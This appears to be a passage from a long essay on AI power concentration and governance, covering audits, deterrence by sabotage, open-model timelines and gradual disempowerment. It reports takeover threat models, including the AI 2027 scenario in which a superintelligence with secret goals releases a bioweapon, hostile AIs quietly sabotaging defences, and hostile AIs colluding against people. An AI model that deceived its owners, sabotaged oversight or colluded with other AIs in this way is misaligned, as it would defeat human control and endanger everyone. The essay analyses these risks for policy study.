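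**Divided military command.** Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. A legislature can require this through the military budget. But merging every AI project into one would remove this safeguard, because only one supplier would be left. Two robot armies that run the same model under different generals are not very independent, since a flaw or loyalty in the model could affect both.

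Legislatures usually control an agency through its budget, but a project that sells AI to the whole economy might not need public money, and Intelsat for AGI is designed to make a profit. The Dutch and Taiwanese companies behind the most advanced chips also have leverage. They could stop deliveries, at least until the project had enough chips to do without them. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. They should secure any keys and inspection rights at that stage too, since they will probably never have more bargaining power.

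### Checks adopted in 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Miotti had argued three years earlier that voluntary commitments from AI companies would not be enough.

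A company that falsely and publicly claimed to follow the Accord might still be open to a lawsuit for deceiving its customers or investors. That would punish the false claim without requiring the company to hire an auditor. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord. That person might well catch a careless company, but a presidential appointee is a poor check on a president who wants to misuse a company's AI.

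Illinois also adopted audit rules for AI developers in 2026. A state's rules are law, so a company cannot drop them when a competitor gets ahead, as it can with a promise. But Congress can override state law, and a state cannot regulate the federal government's operations without federal consent. If the government merged the leading companies into a federal project, Illinois's auditors could lose their legal right to enter just as the danger of a coup increased. Only Congress could give them or anyone else a firm right to inspect the project.

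### Could the leader promise restraint?

Foreign governments have reason to fear even a project with good domestic checks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They think it is unclear whether AI could give one country that ability. But if a nuclear-armed rival believed this was possible, it could attack before the Americans finished, so the United States would benefit from reassuring its rivals.

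Leaders usually make a promise believable by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking it. A president who publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, risks embarrassment by breaking the vow. Patell and Guest argue that a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about embarrassment, and its allies and trading partners may be unable to punish it. They add that its intentions can change if voters elect a new president or if power changes the current one. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country seemed to gain from it.

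They therefore also consider ways to make an attack very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Some of the measures they discuss are less absolute, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI's behaviour, changing the rules on who may use it, and limiting a president's power to go to war. Allied kill switches might also work, if the allies could use them. But under MacAskill's plan China, the country most in need of reassurance, would not be a founding member and would have no switch, so it would have to rely mainly on a promise.

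The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then destroy the rival. The rival therefore sees a 10% risk of being destroyed this way. If it would attack only when that risk was above 8%, the United States would need to lower the 40% estimate to just under 32%. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that estimate would have to fall below 8%. Promises are therefore most useful early, while everyone is still unsure who will win.

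Companies cannot leave this to the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as evidence of American state power. A rival may see little difference between an American company's AI project and an American military one, especially if the government already buys the company's AI.

### How many projects?

Having more AI projects can raise the risk of accidents while lowering the risk of domination. Suppose there are n projects, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and the chance of someone using AI to seize lasting control is 20% divided by n, because rivals can resist one another. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.96^n. Adding the two risks gives about 24% for one project, 18% for two or three, and 36% for ten.

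These numbers are invented, and adding them treats an accident and a seizure of power as equally bad. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

| Accident risk per project | Domination risk with one project | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 24% | 18% | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| 1% | 20% | 21% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
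| 15% | 20% | 35% | 38% | 45% | 60% | 82% |
| 4% | 5% | 9% | 10% | 13% | 19% | 34% |
| 4% | 60% | 64% | 38% | 32% | 30% | 40% |

People who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to have something like the third row in mind, while those who mainly fear tyrants tend to be thinking of something like the fifth. If each project has a 4% risk of an accident, two projects are better than one if a lone project's risk of domination exceeds about 7.7%.

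This result depends on a second project halving the risk of domination, which it may not do. If one project gains a decisive lead, the other cannot resist it, and if their leaders collude, having two makes little difference. In the original example, a second project adds nearly 4 percentage points of accident risk, so it has to cut the risk of domination from 20% to about 16% to avoid raising the overall risk.

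A second project could also make the first one less careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors usually cut back on safety as their number grows. If a lone project had a 4% risk of an accident but competition raised each project's risk to 8%, the total risk for two would be about 15%, nearly four times the risk for one. This assumes that accidents are independent, which they might not be. If all the projects used the same flawed method and failed together, ten projects with an 8% risk each would have a total risk of only 8%.

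The case for a single project therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. In the original example, the safeguards would have to reduce the project's risk of domination from 20% to below about 14% to make it safer than two projects. A government that proposes to merge its country's AI companies should be able to say which outsiders could achieve that reduction, and what they could do if the project denied them access.

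## Many independent AI powers: defence, deterrence and open models

Some people doubt that outsiders could keep a single AI project in check for long. They would rather leave powerful AI with many companies, governments and individuals, and focus on making the world harder to damage.

### Defence without a central defender

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, set out one version of this in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, an idea already known as differential technological development. His main addition is a preference for defences that work without a central authority.

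Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He thinks it could keep such a loose government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. He expects people in places that are easy to attack to live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge. This is plausible, but mountains also protect bad governments, such as North Korea's, so easy defence helps states stay independent of one another but doesn't make them free.

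He also doubts that the public would accept the alternative. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the results suggest that a single AI project might be unpopular.

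In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus reaching a city in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that beep when the virus is present. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the filters halve that to 1.5, and people who take these precautions pass on 60% fewer infections. The average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters it would be 1.92, and the outbreak would keep growing. Nobody in the story has to obey an order, and the filters work even against a germ that no one has identified yet.

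Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who have written about how AI could make ordinary people economically unnecessary, argue that governments tend to take new powers after a catastrophe and keep them. People propose schemes like Bostrom's freedom tags because they fear that anyone might soon be able to kill millions. If defences such as vaccines, secure software and early detection of new germs made that very difficult, the case for central control would be much weaker. Drago and Laine conclude that people who care about liberty should be the keenest supporters of measures against catastrophe.

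They don't expect any single defence to be enough. If four independent layers of defence each stop 80% of attacks, only 16 attacks in 10,000 get through. But if one method defeats two of the layers, 400 get through. Some of their layers also need a government, such as a requirement that companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are. That is a form of central control, though much milder than watching everybody.

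### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend similar policies from a more sceptical starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool. They consider a takeover by superintelligent AI too speculative to justify drastic measures now.

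They particularly object to non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Like a limit on compute, it would have to cover more and more people as models became cheaper to build. If everyone depended on a few companies, one flaw could affect them all. And a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have no practice in coping with misuse when the restrictions failed.

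Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Suppose someone asks a model to write a friendly email inviting a customer to click on a link. Nothing in the request shows whether the sender is a shop or a thief, so training the model to refuse would mostly inconvenience shops. The email provider can see that the same message has gone to a million people, and the browser can detect that the link leads to a fake bank. Those are better places to stop the fraud, and defences there work whichever model wrote the email.

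This is good advice for fraud and for most hacking. A hospital that loses its computers can get by on paper for a week and restore its files. But resilience works only if enough people survive to recover, and they may not after a release of mirror bacteria. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that speculative disasters are a poor basis for policy. They may be right about any particular scenario, but if defenders wait for proof that AI can help cause an unrecoverable disaster, the proof may come too late to act on.

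### How long defenders have

How soon defences have to be ready depends on how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Open-weight models spread them fastest because anyone with enough hardware can run one and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

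An open model may still need expensive machines. Buterin's rule of thumb is that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably do five years later. A criminal gang or a small state could rent the hardware in the meantime, so defenders need to be ready before a laptop can run the model.

Several AI companies now give defenders a head start by releasing their best hacking models to selected organisations first. These organisations use the models to find flaws in their own software and try to repair them before attackers have equally capable models. Whether this works depends on how quickly they repair the flaws. The table is based on the assumption that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems in each period.

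| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A large web company might manage the first row, since its engineers can update all its servers in an afternoon. Hospitals, water companies and factories are often nearer the bottom, because they run old equipment that nobody wants to switch off. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect computers around the world and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England.

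The releases of 2026 point to the same bottleneck. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and software maintainers instead of releasing it to the public. It said then that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. A model can evidently find flaws much faster than people can check a report, write a repair, test it and persuade every owner to install it. The figure comes from the start of the programme, so it doesn't prove that the programme failed.

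OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated at the highest risk level for hacking under its safety rules. According to its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the release began on 3 September with a limited number of organisations, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. If the British estimate of the lag applies to Astra, an open model with similar hacking skills and no reliable way to make it refuse would arrive between January and April 2027.

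For most defenders, then, the lag gives more protection than the few days' head start. Two months of early access would turn a lag of four to seven months into six to nine, provided nobody stole the model or tricked it into helping. If owners fix half the remaining systems every two months, the extra two months would halve the number still exposed when the open model arrived. If they take a year to fix half, the reduction would be only 11%.

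Software defenders have one lasting advantage. Once they have fixed a flaw and everyone has installed the new version, attackers can no longer use that flaw, no matter who gets the next model. If new code contained fewer flaws than old code, perhaps because AI systems checked it, attackers could gradually run out of easy targets. The dangerous period would be the few years when models could find the old flaws but owners had not yet fixed them.

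Nobody can update the human immune system overnight. The covid vaccines were the fastest in history, but the first emergency approval of a fully tested vaccine, in Britain, still came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Most of the world waited longer for doses. Buterin's air filters would help from the first day of an outbreak, but only if people had already installed them. If owners replace ventilation every twenty years and always choose the better kind, only about 3% of buildings will have it after seven months.

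A lag of several months may therefore be enough for a well-run company to protect its servers, but it's far too short to protect a city from a new germ. So the case for releasing models openly is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. A developer could leave dangerous biological data out of training, or decline to publish a model that gives real help to someone making a germ, without withholding every capable model.

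### Would the powers stay in balance?

All this assumes that a dispersed world stays dispersed, and Buterin himself has doubts about that. Some opponents of a single project favour what he calls "polytheistic AI", in which so many companies build so many AIs that none can dominate. He has spent years trying to keep Ethereum decentralised, and says it takes deliberate effort. Prysm, one program for running the network, once had a share of more than 70%, which fell below 45% only because people campaigned for others to switch. He fears that an AI able to improve itself could get so far ahead that no campaign would restore the balance.

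The danger depends on whether progress speeds up. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both double their AI's ability every four months. The leader's AI stays 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If AI research by AIs then cuts the doubling time to one month for both, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. That ends the balance of power, even though neither developer has done anything better than the other.

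In 2025 Buterin disputed the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had helped write. In it, a company builds a superintelligence that secretly has goals of its own and eventually kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument, but he thought that by the time of the attack other people's AIs could have filled the world with sensors, filters and secure computers. He wrote that defence should "armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves", because a hostile AI could turn a central system for hunting down threats into a weapon.

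Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, mostly agreed about the sheep, but pointed out that society deals with murder by catching murderers because it can't give everybody body armour. He also asked who would build the defences. In his scenario, the most capable AIs are all hostile and their owners trust them. These AIs could design many excellent defences and quietly do poor work on the few that would stop them. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI research was speeding up, but at least one of them would also need an AI that actually shared its owners' goals. Making sure the AI shared those goals might put the company more than three months behind.

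Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, defended Buterin in the same discussion. He argued that an AI attempting a takeover would need factories, power stations and robots, which take years to build, so a trustworthy rival six months behind might still have time to respond. Davidson also doubted that the hostile AI could sabotage defensive work unnoticed. Its owners could ask human experts for their best ideas, compare them with the AI's, and become suspicious if the AI had missed something obvious. Kokotajlo replied that companies often neglect sensible precautions, and nobody concludes that they are plotting something.

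Adding more AIs doesn't help if they would all rather cooperate with one another than with people. Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote the coup report, thought that several hostile superintelligences with no friendly one among them would probably join forces and divide the gains. Nielsen has argued that one well-behaved AI does nothing to make an enemy's AI behave better. Small teams can often outperform a leading system a few years later, so the number of developers who must build well-behaved AIs keeps growing. A balance of power among many AIs protects people only if AIs with a good share of that power are on people's side.

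### Deterrence by sabotage

Great powers might preserve a balance of power by threatening to stop any rival that tried to break it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI would sabotage the rival's project. Because every state would expect sabotage, none would try to gain such an advantage.

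The saboteurs would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, perhaps corrupting a training run so that it failed for no apparent reason. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centres far from cities, so that such an attack would kill fewer people, and make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response.

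The threat of sabotage is useful only if states can see what their rivals are doing. A large data centre is visible from space, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to run AI researchers that design their own successors. A state considering sabotage needs to know about the second use, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most destabilising. Spies would supply some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and report on it without revealing its secrets, but this raises the same problem of trust as Carlsmith's AI reviewer of safety cases.

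Imperfect knowledge leads to attacks on the wrong targets. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of these but also 10% of the ordinary ones. Only 32% of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked them all would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one. It would also miss a tenth of the dangerous ones.

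MAIM is also less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles on submarines can wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds and may lose the chance if it waits for better evidence. In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that states would be unsure how close a rival was to success and whether sabotage would stop it, and that both doubts could make a crisis worse. The rival would also disperse its computers, bury them or guard them better, as Iraq hid its enrichment work after Israel bombed its reactor.

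Some of this may already happen without anyone adopting it as a doctrine, since governments do spy on one another's technology companies, and a great power would probably act if another prepared to dominate it. Hendrycks and colleagues largely present MAIM as a description of this situation. But MAIM can only involve a few states with large, visible projects. Nobody can bomb an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists and rogue states. On that point they agree with supporters of non-proliferation and disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

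### Losing control with nobody taking it

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose control of a world with many AI powers even if defence and deterrence both work. They point out that governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. AI could fill more and more of these roles, which would weaken the need for people even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction.

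Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. A policy that makes people 10% poorer costs it about 8% of its revenue, so the finance minister will object. If that share falls to 10% because most revenue comes from companies run by AI, the same policy costs the government about 1%, and it has much less financial reason to look after people. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil tend to neglect their citizens.

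Competition makes it hard for anyone to refuse. A company that has a person approve every important decision will be slower than one that doesn't. If companies that keep human approval lose a tenth of their market share every year, they will have 35% of their original share after ten years and 12% after twenty. A government that protected them would come under the pressure Dafoe describes, as less protective neighbours grew richer and stronger. Kulveit and colleagues add that the effects reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on lobbying, and a government that no longer needs taxpayers has less reason to resist.

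Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described a more extreme outcome in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies automate their management one by one and increasingly trade with one another. They form a "production web" that people can neither understand nor stop. Each company is profitable, and most appear to serve some customer, but the web gradually uses up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and clean air. Stopping any one company would achieve nothing, since another would take its place. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 in his argument about unchecked evolution.

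In the discussion below the essay, Christiano doubted that this could go so far if each AI faithfully served its owner, since the owners need air too and could ask their AIs to warn them and help them reach an agreement. This is a strong reply to the deadly version of the story, but a weaker one to a slow loss of influence, which may be comfortable for the owners and hard for anyone else to reverse.

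The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope. Norway earns a lot from oil and still looks after its people, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found any. Most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, since pensioners vote. Governments therefore have reasons besides economic usefulness to look after their citizens. But elections work because officials, soldiers and judges accept the results, and governments could hand those jobs to AI.

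It is hard to say when such a loss would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city whose buses drive themselves has lost nothing important if the council can change the routes or hire drivers. A country is in a much worse position if its army, tax office and power grid depend on AIs that nobody could switch off for a week without disaster, even if its parliament still has the legal right to switch them off.

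### Who could steer such a world?

Buterin would first let people sue the users of an AI that causes harm, and also the companies that build it or offer it as a service, since many users couldn't pay. More unusually, he would make the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the damage it does with that equipment, which would give every company a reason to secure its computers. Liability adapts to new technology better than a rule based on the cost of training. But a company worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage stands to lose at most 1% of that amount, unless the law makes it buy insurance. Buterin also concedes that lawsuits mostly can't reach armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

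Someone also has to pay for defences that protect everybody, because a company can't easily charge for them. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up donations to the projects that donors choose. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so it gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This favours projects with wide support over those with one rich donor. In Buterin's experience it also rewards popularity and neglects obscure work that other projects depend on, which is a serious fault in a method for funding security.

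Buterin has since put more emphasis on limiting large organisations. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports on his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, which treats the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three forces that people need but have reason to fear. Adversarial interoperability means building products that work with a dominant company's system without its permission, such as an app that shows a social network's posts in a different order. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* describes a broader policy of "mandatory diffusion", which would force closed companies to open up their systems. Both suit software better than machinery, because a rival can write an app in a month but can't copy ASML's factories that way. A discussion recorded in Yak Collective's *Vitalik's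 Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026) covered the limits of applying "software thinking" to physical things.

Open systems do little about gradual disempowerment, since they may intensify the competition that causes it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy and government still depends on people, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing income from AI to support human participation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on existing regulators, reports of AI accidents, and protection for whistleblowers. An ordinary government could do most of this. But the taxes and oversight cost money, so a country that adopts them when others don't will face competitive pressure to drop them.

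In the longer term, Buterin wants to keep people in the loop by making them faster. He would have developers build tools instead of independent agents, then connect people to those tools more and more closely, eventually through brain implants. This might let people keep up with AI, but it would give extraordinary power to whoever controlled the implants, so he wants security-minded open-source groups to lead the work.

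Kokotajlo prefers an international agreement to govern AI development. He says this would be "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A politics student in the same discussion replied that the Council's five permanent members use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies, and would do the same with AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this defect too.

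Buterin accepts that even if AI power is dispersed, the world might need an emergency brake. If liability proved too weak, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not shut down one country and spare another. A 90% cut would set developers back by seven months to about two years, based on Barnett's range of estimates for how fast algorithms improve.

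This central authority is small and has one crude power, which makes it harder to abuse than most. But the system would need to tolerate some missed weekly signatures. If each body had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, there would be a 79% chance that the world's AI data centres would stop at least once in the first year without anyone having decided to stop them. Inspectors would still have to check that no army was using chips made without the lock.
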